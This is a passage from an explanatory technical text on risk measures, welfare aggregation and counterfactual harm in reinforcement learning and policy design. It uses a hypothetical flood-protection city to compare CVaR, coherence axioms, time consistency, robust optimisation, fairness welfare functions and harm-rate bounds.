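Spectral measures are weighted mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, as Moghimi and Ku (2025) explain in *Beyond CVaR*. The average loss is itself a CVaR, over the worst 100% of cases, so a council can mix it with the average loss in the worst tenth. If the worst tenth gets weight w and the overall average gets the rest, plan A scores $(5 + 45w)m. That exceeds plan C's $6m once w is above about 2%, so in this example even a small weight on the worst tenth leads the city to buy insurance.

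### The same caution in money and in person-days

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, money | $5m | $7m | $6m | A |
| Standard deviation, money | $15m | $21m | 0 | C |
| VaR at 10%, money | 0 | 0 | $6m | A and B |
| CVaR, worst 10%, money | $50m | $70m | $6m | C |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 per $m | $6.3m | $9.7m | $6m | C |
| Average, person-days | 3,200 | 1,300 | 3,200 | B |
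| CVaR, worst 10%, person-days | 32,000 | 13,000 | 32,000 | B |

When losses are measured in money, a cautious objective favours insurance. Plan B costs the same as plan A in a calm year and $20m more in a storm year, so it cannot beat plan A under any risk measure that never rewards extra losses. When losses are measured in person-days, plan B is at least as good as the other plans in both kinds of year, so no such measure can rank it behind them.

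Giving more weight to the worst possible losses therefore does not correct a wrong outcome measure. If the measure counts only money, that extra weight determines whether the city insures its budget, but it does not prevent Harbour from flooding.

Adding person-days to the money at a fixed price only partly solves the problem. Plan B wins on the average total if the price is above about $1,050 per person-day, but on the CVaR of that total over the worst 10% of years, it wins only above about $3,370. At $2,000, for example, plan C has the lowest storm-year total, at $70m, compared with $96m for plan B and $114m for plan A. The insurer's payment offsets the days without water, although none of it goes to the people who went without. The more cautious objective has therefore made the policy less likely to protect Harbour. The city can avoid this by measuring the tail of the harm separately from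 the tail of the cost, for instance by giving the harm its own limit.

### Axioms written for money

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure "coherent" if it satisfies four axioms. Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms through an imaginary agency that licenses robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit an amount ρ(L) to cover the costs it might cause. Majumdar and Pavone state that these costs are in money, so each axiom needs a new argument before anyone applies it to harm to people.

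**Monotonicity** requires that if a plan's losses are at least as high as another's in every outcome, its risk is at least as high too. This extends easily to harm to people. It rules out plan B when losses are measured in money and favours plan B when they are measured in person-days. But it compares totals, so it does not protect a district whose losses rise while the city's total falls.

**Cash invariance**, also called translation invariance, means that a guaranteed extra loss c adds exactly c to the risk: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c. For example, a guaranteed extra bill of $1m adds $1m to the required deposit. It also follows that ρ(L − ρ(L)) = 0, so the deposit is just large enough to make the risk acceptable.

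Only part of this makes sense for deaths. It is reasonable for a plan certain to kill five people to have a risk of five deaths, and for a sixth certain death to raise the figure by one. This keeps the result in an understandable unit. But a city cannot hold lives in reserve and hand them over after the storm, so "a risk of twelve deaths" is not an amount the city could set aside to make the plan acceptable. If deaths are first converted into dollars, the deposit makes sense again, but the objective implies that enough money makes up for any number of deaths. The same kind of exchange favors Plan C when the objective adds person-days to dollars.

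**Positive homogeneity** means that multiplying every loss by ten multiplies the risk by ten. This is harmless when only the units change, such as from days to hours, but doubtful when a disaster gets larger. A flood that injures 1,000 people may be more than ten times as bad as one that injures 100, because the hospitals run out of beds. A designer can account for this by counting the extra deaths in the outcome measure, or by using a risk measure that is not positively homogeneous, such as the entropic risk measure.

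**Subadditivity** is the axiom that the risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks. In finance, it reflects the benefit of spreading investments. Suppose Harbour and Hill each had a 10% chance a year of losing 10,000 person-days, but never in the same year. The CVaR over the worst 10% of years would be 10,000 person-days for each district and also for the whole city. A bank with two such investments would need less capital than two banks with one each, but adding the districts' losses together before calculating the risk makes no resident safer. Majumdar and Pavone themselves question the axiom for some robot tasks whose parts can't be carried out separately.

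They add two further axioms. The first is that the risks of losses which always rise and fall together add up, because spreading risk across such losses brings no benefit. The second, law invariance, is that measured risk depends only on the probabilities of the losses. A measure of harm that satisfies this axiom therefore can't reflect Hansson's distinction between accepted and imposed risks.

CVaR, the average and the worst case satisfy all six axioms, and every measure that does so is a mixture of CVaRs. VaR fails subadditivity, and the entropic measure fails both subadditivity and homogeneity. Mean plus variance fails monotonicity, which is the hardest failure to defend where people are concerned. (Majumdar and Pavone credit it only with law invariance, but it is also cash-invariant, since adding a constant does not change the variance.)

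### A plan for January that looks wrong in March

Real flood policies involve decisions over many years, so it matters when risk is evaluated. A static risk measure evaluates the total loss once, from the starting point, while a dynamic risk measure makes a new evaluation at every step. The two agree for averages but can conflict for CVaR.

Suppose that each March the weather service warns of a dangerous season with probability 10%, and that nothing happens in years without a warning. After a warning, the city can evacuate early, which certainly leads to 4,000 person-days without services, or it can wait. Waiting leads to 20,000 person-days without services with probability 10% and 1,000 otherwise, or 2,900 on average.

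In January, the worst 10% of years are exactly the years with a warning. CVaR at 10% is therefore the average loss over those years, which is 2,900 person-days for waiting and 4,000 for evacuating, so the city plans to wait. When the warning arrives in March, the city applies the same measure again. If it waits, the worst 10% of the remaining possibilities all involve 20,000 person-days, so evacuating has the lower CVaR.

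This violates time consistency. A dynamic risk measure is time-consistent if a plan that is no riskier than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow is also no riskier today. Evacuating is less risky after a warning and equally risky without one, yet the measure rates it as riskier in January. This is a practical problem for decision support because the officials who chose the objective in January may well reject the resulting advice in March.

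The usual recursion, which adds each step's reward to the value of the next state, works only if today's evaluation agrees with tomorrow's. It is correct for averages, because averaging the averages gives the overall average, but taking the CVaR of the CVaRs does not give the overall CVaR. In the evacuation example, the step-by-step calculation gives 20,000 for waiting, which is the average over the worst 1% of years instead of the worst 10%.

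A designer can accept that and define risk step by step. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, recall a theorem that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form:

ρ(L₁, …, L_T) = L₁ + ρ₁( L₂ + ρ₂( L₃ + … ) )

The usual recursion then works, but the result is hard to interpret and can be extremely cautious. For plan A over thirty years, with independent storms and no discounting, the expected loss is $150m, and the average over the worst 10% of thirty-year periods is about $305m. Nested CVaR at 10% gives $1.5bn, which is the loss if a storm struck every year. The probability of that is one in 10³⁰.

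The entropic measure avoids the conflict because its exponential turns a sum of losses into a product. With the same β, the comparison between waiting and evacuating is therefore the same in January and March.

### A recursion that promised too much

Many researchers wanted to keep the static CVaR, which is easy to explain to a council, but still compute it step by step. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a popular method that treats the current risk level as part of the state, so the level might start at 10% and move to 40% or 3% as events unfold. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover them with a grid, and researchers generally believed that a fine enough grid would give the best policy.

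*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false no matter how fine the grid is. Its counterexample has a single decision. The decision-maker starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the decision-maker chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 40% and gains 100 with probability 60%. In the second, the reward is always 10. The aim is to maximize the average over the worst half of outcomes.

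With the gamble, the worst half of outcomes consists of the losses of 50 and some of the rewards of 10, and averages −14. With the safe action, it averages 0, so the true optimum is 0. The recursion returns 4, which no policy can achieve.

The error arises because the recursion reverses the order of two choices. CVaR equals the expected outcome after an imaginary opponent shifts probability towards bad outcomes as far as a limit allows. In the real problem, the decision-maker commits to a policy before the opponent responds. In the recursion, the opponent first divides the allowed shift between the two states, and the decision-maker then picks the best action for that division. Choosing second is an advantage, so the computed value can be too high. The CVaR formula is correct for a policy that is already fixed, because the decision-maker has nothing left to choose.

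Hau and colleagues found that a similar recursion for EVaR was wrong even for fixed policies. A step-by-step decomposition does hold for VaR, because its formula contains a second maximisation where CVaR has a minimisation, and the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the result. This is inconvenient for anyone choosing a measure by the coherence axioms, which CVaR and EVaR satisfy but VaR does not.

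*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows that the bad policies result from an evaluation gap, which is the value the recursion reports for a policy minus the policy's true CVaR. The gap arises when the recursion requires incompatible risk levels for the same policy at once. Godbout and Durand also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting risk level. They advise choosing one risk level and training for it. A council therefore cannot expect to buy one policy and adjust its caution later.

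### What newer methods offer

An older approach, which Hau and colleagues' result does not affect, adds the loss so far to the state instead of the risk level. For a fixed reserve q, the CVaR formula is an average, so ordinary learning works as long as the state includes how much of q has been used. The computer then searches for the best q. But the running total can take any value, which makes the problem much larger.

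The algorithm in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) develops this idea by trying different starting budgets, keeping the best one, and updating that budget after every reward. Moghimi and Ku extend the approach to spectral measures. Their method learns the whole distribution of returns, uses it to update the weight on each part of the tail, and repeats. They prove that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, which is a weaker guarantee than reaching the best possible policy.

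Their method can also show how a policy's caution changes over time. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a related result that, under technical conditions, minimising a static CVaR is time-consistent if the risk level is allowed to vary. In the evacuation example, the level would move from 10% in January to 100% after a warning, so officials could at least see that the policy had become indifferent to risk when the danger was greatest. The paper adds that the sequence of levels is difficult to work out in general.

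"Time-consistent" is a weaker recommendation than it sounds. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) notes that the step-by-step equations for a static risk measure are not unique, so what counts as consistent depends on which equations the designer uses. Under certain assumptions, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) even constructs a nested risk measure to fit a given policy.

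Ruszczyński and Zhang keep nested measures but make them milder and easier to learn. Their simplest version samples a small number N of possible next states, takes the worst, and averages the result over many repetitions. With N = 2, plan A has a yearly risk of $9.5m, compared with an average of $5m and a CVaR of $50m. Their guarantee on learning speed contains the factor N^(T−1), where T is the number of steps. With N = 2 and thirty yearly steps, this factor is about 540 million, so the guarantee is of little use for flood planning.

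*Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) points out that, for a policy that runs indefinitely, a static measure either stops at some date and ignores everything afterwards or requires unlimited memory. The paper proposes measures of long-run performance instead. It also rejects nested measures, arguing that time consistency stops new observations from changing which option looks riskier. That objection seems too strong, because the usual definition of time consistency restricts only comparisons that hold in every possible situation. A policy can still react to new information, such as a storm warning.

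### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations assume that the city knows the chance of a storm. Under deep uncertainty, experts do not know the probabilities, or cannot agree on them or on the right model. For example, climate scenarios usually come without probabilities.

Robust optimisation replaces the single model with a set U of models and looks for the policy with the best result under the worst of them:

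min over policies π of max over models P in U of E_P[ L(π) ]

Suppose the yearly chance of a storm is between 5% and 20%, and the insurance premium stays the same. The worst-case averages in money are $10m for plan A, $14m for plan B and $6m for plan C. In person-days, they are 6,400 for plan A, 2,600 for plan B and 6,400 for plan C. Plan C has the lowest worst-case average in money and plan B has the lowest in person-days, as with CVaR.

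*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this resemblance, which is that every coherent measure equals a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. At α = 10%, the storm's probability can therefore rise from 10% to 100%, but an outcome with probability zero stays at zero. If the simulation assumes that the Harbour wall always holds, even the most cautious CVaR includes no year in which the wall fails, whereas the set U can include a model in which it does.

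When decisions span many years, the shape of U determines whether a computer can solve the problem. The standard assumption, called rectangularity, lets the worst case vary independently from state to state. The usual recursion then works, but the policy prepares for the worst case in every state at once. Static CVaR sets one limit for the entire sequence of events, which is more realistic but much harder to compute. Grand-Clément also describes a compromise known as "lightning does not strike twice", which caps how often the world can depart from the expected model. The method for solving it requires the decision-maker to observe the true transition probabilities along the way, but a city observes only whether a storm came.

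The choice of models can affect the result more than the choice of algorithm. Suppose someone adds a model in which plan B's wall fails in every storm, so that Harbour loses 30,000 person-days and Hill loses 8,000. The loss in plan B's worst storm is then 38,000 person-days, compared with 32,000 under plan A, so robust optimisation selects plan A even if every engineer considers the failure very unlikely.

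An alternative is to minimise the largest regret, which is the difference between a plan's result and the best result possible under the same model. If the wall holds, plan A has a regret of 19,000 person-days per storm. If it fails, plan B has a regret of 6,000. This rule therefore selects plan B, again without using a probability that the wall will fail.

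## Whose losses are combined, and how

A total does not depend on who bears the losses. Suppose engineers offer the flood city a plan D, which protects Hill completely and installs pumps in Harbour. Under plan D, a storm leaves Harbour without services for 12,000 person-days and Hill for none. Under plan B, Harbour loses 5,000 person-days of services and Hill loses 8,000. The totals are 12,000 for plan D and 13,000 for plan B, so a policy that minimises the total recommends plan D. It would still recommend plan D if Hill bore all 12,000, or if each district bore 6,000.

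A welfare function is a formula that combines the benefits or losses of several people or groups into one number. It is the W in the general risk objective, and a plain sum is one version of it.

### From the average to the worst-off

Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use two families of welfare functions. The first is the power mean, or p-mean:

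W_p(v) = ( (v₁^p + … + v_g^p) / g )^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

Here vᵢ is the benefit to group i and g is the number of groups. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian case. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (v₁ × … × v_g)^(1/g), known as Nash welfare. As p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the smallest benefit, so only the worst-off group counts. Economists associate that rule with the philosopher John Rawls.

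The second family, generalised Gini welfare, sorts the groups from worst-off to best-off and takes a weighted sum:

W_w(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + w_g v₍g₎

The weights add up to 1 and never increase along the list, so the worst-off group has the largest weight or shares it.

Both formulas take benefits as inputs, so we restate the flood losses as the number of days with services that an average resident has in the 30 days after a storm. We assume that each district has 1,000 residents and leave out costs.

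| Plan | Harbour | Hill | Average (p = 1) | Nash (p = 0) | Gini, weights ⅔ and ⅓ | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 28 | 14 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| D | 18 | 30 | 24 | 23.24 | 22 | 18 |
| B | 25 | 22 | 23.5 | 23.45 | 23 | 22 |

Only the average favours plan D. In the p-mean family the ranking switches at about p = 0.3, and in the Gini family it switches once the worse-off district has more than 56% of the weight. Another option is to apply a power mean directly to the losses, with an exponent above 1 to give large losses extra weight. With an exponent of 2, plan D scores about 8,500 person-days and plan B about 6,700, so plan B is again better.

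The Nash result depends on the counting period. If the city counts services over 60 days instead of 30, every figure for the two districts rises by 30. Plan D then has the higher geometric mean, 53.7 against 53.5, although no resident's loss has changed. The rankings under the average, the Gini function and the worst-off rule stay the same.

Gini welfare differs from the Gini index, which measures only inequality. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two people. The first option costs them 1 and 2, and the second costs them 3 each. The index is 1/6 for the first option and 0 for the second, so minimising inequality selects the second, which is worse for both people. A flood policy rewarded only for equality could reduce service to Hill until Hill was as badly served as Harbour.

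Grouping people also hides differences inside each group. A district's average can look tolerable while one nursing home has no water for the whole month. If the districts differ in size, a formula that weights them equally gives each resident of a smaller district more influence.

### Which comparisons between people a formula needs

To add Harbour's losses to Hill's, one has to believe that a day without services is equally bad in both places. Other welfare functions require different beliefs. Hall and colleagues sort them by the comparisons that a designer is willing to trust:

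| Welfare function | Comparison it relies on | Example from the flood city |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | Who is worse off, but not by how much | Under plan D, Harbour is worse off than Hill |
| Nash, with a benchmark | Ratios between one group's own gains | Plan D gives Harbour 72% of the days that plan B gives it |
| Weighted sum | The size of gains and losses across groups | Moving from D to B costs Hill 8 days and gains Harbour 7 |
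| Average plus an inequality term | Both levels and differences across groups | Under plan D, Harbour is 12 days worse off than Hill |

Nash welfare suits a city that cannot tell how much a day matters in each district. If every day in Hill mattered twice as much, the product of the two benefits would double under every plan and the ranking would stay the same, but a ranking based on their sum could change. Nash welfare does need a benchmark, the worst case from which gains are counted. In the table of plans, the benchmark is a month without any services, and the change from 30 days to 60 altered the ranking because it moved this benchmark.

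Power means with exponents between these cases require stronger comparisons between people, such as "Bob is three times as satisfied as Alice", according to the appendix of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* A survey of life satisfaction can hardly support such a statement, so a designer who picks p = 0.3 because it seems a moderate compromise has made a strong assumption about what the data mean.

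A common workaround is to divide each group's loss by the range of losses it could face. Hall and colleagues show that the ranking of two options can then depend on a third. Option x gives two people losses of 2 and 4, option y gives them 4 and 2, and option z gives them 3 each. After the division, x and y tie. If z instead gives them losses of 1 and 8, the ranges change and x beats y. Someone who wanted x could therefore get it by adding a suitably bad option.

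### A fair chance or a fair result

The discussion so far has assumed fixed losses. When losses depend on chance, one can combine people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (ex ante) or combine their outcomes afterwards (ex post). Since the 1950s, economists have argued about which to use.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is the main argument that a sum is the only consistent choice. It assumes that the planner and every person affected rank gambles by expected utility, which means averaging a number attached to each outcome according to its probability. It also assumes that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everybody affected is indifferent. It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. A coin toss between two options has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each individual and for the planner. Because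 the planner's utility depends only on the individuals' utilities, this property rules out curved formulas such as the minimum or the product. The theorem does not supply the weights, and Hall and colleagues note that comparisons between people enter through them.

When losses are summed across people, it makes no difference whether we average over possible outcomes before or after summing, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. If Harsanyi's assumptions hold, the ex ante and ex post approaches therefore give the same result.

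Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's assumptions in 1967. In his case, two people have equal needs, but only one of them can have a place, say in a flood shelter. The place is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Giving it to either person is equally good, so under Harsanyi's assumptions a coin toss is no better than simply giving it to one of them. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. The table adds two more options.

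| Option | Expected total | Smaller expected benefit (ex ante) | Expected smaller benefit (ex post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the place to one person | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the place | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Let them share it, worth 0.4 to each | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss a coin for two places or none | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a coin toss decides which of two people gets the only place, each has an expected benefit of 0.5, so the smaller expected benefit rises from 0 to 0.5. But one of them still gets nothing however the coin lands, so the expected value of the smaller benefit stays at 0.

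Diamond's view has an awkward consequence if the coin favours the first person. Before anyone hands over the place, the second person's prospects are 0 again, so the rule that justified the toss now recommends another. To avoid this, someone who holds Diamond's view has to count past chances, which the planner must then remember. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that if fair treatment matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome, because losing a fair toss is better than being passed over without one. The theorem then still holds, but the learned policy needs a measure of fair treatment in its reward.

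Marc Fleurbaey took the ex post side in *Assessing risky social situations* (2010), which defends a class of criteria called the expected equally distributed equivalent. For each possible outcome, one finds the level of well-being that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it, then averages these levels, weighted by their probabilities. One of Fleurbaey's examples is the expected value of the smallest utility, shown in the last column of the table. Under this criterion, an outcome in which one person has 1 and the other has 0 is as good as one in which both have 0. A milder version might treat it as equivalent to both having 0.3.

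The case for this approach is strongest when the planner knows the final pattern in advance. Before the toss for one place, everybody knows that one person will have a place and the other will not. Not knowing who will lose doesn't make that pattern less unequal. The approach also distinguishes this toss from the toss for two places or none, which looks identical to each person beforehand. In the second toss, both people always get the same outcome, so the ex ante and ex post scores agree.

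The ex post rule has a drawback when the two people can share. Sharing would give each a certain 0.4, and both would rather take the coin toss, with its expected 0.5, but the rule requires them to share. Fleurbaey proves a general result about this conflict between aversion to inequality and respect for what people prefer in advance.

Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that equity in public risk can also conflict with the wish to avoid disasters. Suppose that a project exposes one person to a 20% chance of death and another to none, while an alternative exposes each to an independent 10% chance. Expected deaths are 0.2 either way, and most people would call the alternative fairer. But two deaths are impossible under the original project, while the alternative has a 1% chance of two deaths, an 18% chance of one and an 81% chance of none. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths and prefers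 the equal risks must therefore prefer the wider spread of deaths. A policy that minimises conditional value at risk over the worst 10% of cases would instead put the whole risk on one person, because average deaths in those cases are 1.0 for the concentrated risk and 1.1 for the equal one.

### The same choice inside a learning algorithm

In reinforcement learning with several groups, each group i has its own return Gᵢ. Researchers in the field distinguish two objectives by the order of averaging and welfare:

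- Scalarised expected return, or SER: W( E[G₁], …, E[G_g] )
- Expected scalarised return, or ESR: E[ W( G₁, …, G_g ) ]

SER is the ex ante order and ESR is the ex post order. With the worst-off rule, Diamond's coin toss scores 0.5 under SER and 0 under ESR. SER makes sense when the same people face the same lottery so often that their luck evens out. A city goes through its next thirty years only once, which is a reason to prefer ESR for flood planning.

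Decisions over time add a choice between computing welfare at every step and computing it from the totals at the end. Hall and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with a burdensome task that two people have to do twice. Each time, either one person does it alone and bears a burden of 10, or they split it and bear 8 each. The scores below apply the worst-off rule to these burdens, so lower is better.

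| Policy | Each step, ex ante | Each step, ex post | Totals, ex ante (SER) | Totals, ex post (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Take turns | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Toss a coin for who goes first, then take turns | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Splitting the task is the best policy when welfare is computed ex post at each step, but the worst when it is computed on the totals. Tossing a coin each time to decide who does the task works well ex ante, but half the time the same person does it twice, which lowers the policy's score under expected scalarised returns (ESR).

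Hall and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of a bus operator dividing four spare buses between a city centre and a suburb over seven days. The objective protected whichever zone gained less. The ex ante policies nearly equalised the zones' gains in a typical week, but left a large gap in a week when demand in the centre was high every day. The ESR policy tracked what each zone had received and corrected imbalances during the week, so the final gap was much smaller in both cases.

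Planned compensation can also fail to arrive. In another of their simulations, a controller divided electricity among households by planning several hours ahead, carrying out only the first step and then planning again. Under the worst-off rule, one household received no grid energy at first because the plan repaid it later, but the controller never carried out the later part of any plan, so the repayment might never come. When the researchers reduced the capacity of a power line, the worst-off rule spread the burden in the forecasts, but in operation it burdened the hardest-hit household even more than a plain sum did. Compared with the sum, the total cost was 13% higher under the worst-off rule and 4% higher under Nash welfare.

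### Why the ordinary recursion fails

If welfare is a weighted sum, a designer can add up the groups' weighted rewards at each step and use Q-learning as usual. With other welfare functions, the recursion in Q-learning fails, and how it fails depends on the order of aggregation.

Under ESR, another day of services is worth more to the district that has had fewer so far, but an ordinary state doesn't record how many days each district has had. Hall and colleagues add each group's running total to the state and apply W once, at the end. The recursion then works again, as it does with the running total for CVaR, but over more states. If each district's total can take 100 values, the number of states is multiplied by 10,000 for two districts and by 10²⁰ for ten.

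Under SER, the value of an action depends on what the policy would have done in cases that did not occur. Giving the shelter place to the first person is right only if the second had an equal chance, so nobody can judge the action by itself. Cousins and colleagues show how this can make a standard method for repeatedly improving a policy fail. Suppose a place becomes free at every step, and the current policy always gives it to the first person. Because the second person can expect nothing under this policy, the method switches every place to them. In the next round it switches everything back, and with a discount factor of 0.5 or more it never settles.

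The best policy can also depend on the starting point. If the first person already has one place and γ is 0.9, the fair policy gives them each later place with probability 44%, so that both people have an expected return of 5. If the computer replans one step later without a record of that first place, it recommends 50%.

There is a way to compute SER policies without the recursion. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times, discounted, that a policy takes action a in state s. Each group's expected return is then a plain sum:

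E[Gᵢ] = Σ d(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a)

where Rᵢ is the reward of group i. The computer looks for the d that maximises W of these returns, under the condition that visits to each state match the arrivals from other states. For welfare functions that never favour inequality, such as those above, this is a convex problem, in which every local best is also the overall best. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the sum of d over all actions in that state. For Diamond's case the answer is a half each. The method needs a known model and a number for every pair of state and action, which limits it to fairly small problems. A designer who cannot settle on one welfare function can also compute a set of policies that covers many of them.

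A computer that learns from experience may also miss the best compromise if it explores on behalf of each person separately. Cousins and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose benefits to two people are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (⅔, ⅔). The third action is best under the worst-off rule, but it is neither person's favourite, so separate exploration gives little reason to try it. Their algorithm, E⁴, explores until it has learned enough about the relevant states, then outputs a policy. They prove a limit on the number of exploratory actions, but warn that those actions may harm some groups unfairly.

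### What a proof of alignment requires

Berdoz and Wattenhofer asked when one can prove in advance that a policy serves a whole society. They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected discounted welfare is within ε of the best achievable. They compute welfare in each state before averaging over possible outcomes. The usual recursion therefore still works, but a good year for Harbour cannot make up for a bad one.

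Their main condition concerns the model of the world. For every state and action, it requires

D_KL( p ‖ p̂ ) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

D_KL measures how far the model's probabilities p̂ are from the true ones p, and ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible welfare. With γ = 0.97 and ε set to a tenth of ΔW, which is a generous tolerance, the limit on D_KL is about one billionth. If the true chance of a storm is 10%, the model's estimate must be within about 0.0014 percentage points of that. To estimate it that closely from past storms, the city would need roughly 500 million years of records. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rougher model may still yield a good policy, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

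The policy also requires asking a sample of people how satisfied they would be in simulated futures. For average welfare, the required sample stops growing once the population is large. The theorem excludes the worst-off rule, because a sample can easily miss the worst-off person. A random sample of 1,000 people out of 100,000 would do so 99% of the time. The proof also assumes that people can judge an entire future state of society and that their preferences stay the same. It does not cover people who answer strategically.

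Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions. They propose a weaker use: using the calculation to check another policy's actions and block any that might lead to a state from which no policy could restore acceptable welfare. If the model is inaccurate, few actions pass the check, and the restricted policy may take no action at all.

### Rewards that include other people's prospects

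All these methods need a list of groups and their rewards. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, studied a simpler case, in which a learner has its own task and others use the same environment afterwards. When the learner finishes in state s′, it receives an extra reward α₂F(s′), where α₂ sets how much the others count. The researchers tried three versions of F, all based on V(s′), the return that others can expect from then on. These were the average of V(s′), its worst case, and the average of min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. The last version penalises a decline but gives no credit for an improvement.

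In a simulated kitchen, a learner without the extra reward left the fridge open and spoiled the next user's ingredients. With the reward, the learner took one more step to close the door. It also took two steps to disinfect the kitchen for a user with a peanut allergy. An earlier method, based only on whether the learner itself could do the next task, did not account for the allergy because the learner had none.

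Giving more weight to others did not always help. In a larger simulation, a small α₂ made the learner return a key that the next user needed, with little loss to itself. With a large α₂, it spent so much effort carrying materials for the next user that the average reward of the two fell. The researchers also acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, so the weights again depend on comparisons between people. If V does not accurately reflect what others need, the extra reward can encourage harm.

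The choice of F changed what the learner did even when everyone wanted the same thing. In one test, six users in different places all wanted to play with a doll, and the learner decided where to leave it. When F was the average, the learner left the doll near the majority. When F was the worst case, it left the doll in the best spot for the most distant user. When F penalised only declines, it put the doll back where it had found it, because any move would have left one user worse off.

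## Harm compared with what would have happened otherwise

A policy can improve the average outcome and still make many people worse off. In *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Jin and Egami (2026) describe an intervention that leaves 60% of a group better off than they would have been without it, and the other 40% worse off by the same amount. A policy that maximises the average outcome applies this intervention to everybody.

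Accepting a slightly lower average outcome can sometimes prevent much of this harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example of four patients who each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. If all four have medication at the second point, the total is 29 and that share falls to a quarter.

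### Two outcomes for each person

Suppose the flood city can move nursing-home residents inland before a storm or leave them where they are. Let Y(1) be 1 if a resident would be well a month after being moved, and 0 otherwise. Define Y(0) the same way for staying. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Every resident has both, but only one happens, depending on whether the city moves them.

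| | Well if they stay | Unwell if they stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Well if moved** | Unaffected | Helped |
| **Unwell if moved** | Harmed | Unaffected |

The harm rate is the share of people in the "harmed" cell:

harm rate = P( Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0 )

If the outcome is a quantity, such as days in good health, one can also measure the size of the harm:

expected harm = E[ max( 0, Y(0) − Y(1) ) ]

Expected benefit has the same formula with the two outcomes swapped, and the average effect of moving people is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. An average gain of 10 percentage points could therefore mean that the move helps 10% of residents and harms nobody, or helps 50% and harms 40%.

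### Which alternative is the baseline

Harm can be measured against baselines other than staying put. For the flood plans, the city could compare each district's losses under a plan with its losses under no protection or current practice, or with a minimum standard. Without protection, Harbour would lose 30,000 person-days of services in a storm, the same as under plan A, and Hill would lose 8,000, the same as under plan B.

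| Baseline | Harm under plan A | Harm under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 |
| Current practice, if plan A is in place | 0 | 6,000, in Hill |
| Minimum standard of at most 10,000 per district | 20,000, in Harbour | 0 |

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) chooses the baseline according to the question. It would compare a drug with a placebo to find out whether the drug harms patients, and a doctor's treatment with standard clinical practice to find out whether the doctor was negligent. For a public body, no action is a lenient baseline, because almost any flood wall is better than none. Using current practice as the baseline favours whoever already does well under it. A minimum standard is the easiest baseline to apply, because one only has to compare it with what happened, but it also counts as harm losses that no available plan could have prevented.

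### What a perfect trial cannot show

With no action or current practice as the baseline, the harm rate depends on what would have happened to the same person. A trial can't supply that, however large it is. Suppose the city moves a random half of the residents, and 60% of them are well a month later, compared with 50% of those who stayed. These two shares are compatible with very different effects on individuals:

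| Share of residents | If nobody is harmed | If as many as possible are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Well either way | 50% | 10% |
| Helped by the move | 10% | 50% |
| Harmed by the move | 0% | 40% |
| Unwell either way | 40% | 0% |

In both columns, 50% of people are well if they stay and 60% are well if moved. Anyone harmed would be well if they stayed but unwell if moved. Only 40% would be unwell if moved, so at most 40% can be harmed.

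For the lower limit, let m₀ be the share who do well untreated and m₁ the share who do well treated. The difference m₀ − m₁ equals the share harmed minus the share helped, so if it is positive, at least that many people are harmed. The limits are therefore

max( 0, m₀ − m₁ ) ≤ harm rate ≤ min( m₀, 1 − m₁ )

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that the two outcome rates alone cannot narrow this range. More participants would give better estimates of the 50% and 60% rates, but every harm rate from 0 to 40% would still be consistent with those rates.

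Information about the residents helps because we can calculate the limits within each group and then average them. Suppose half of the residents depend on electrical equipment, such as oxygen machines, that a power cut would stop.

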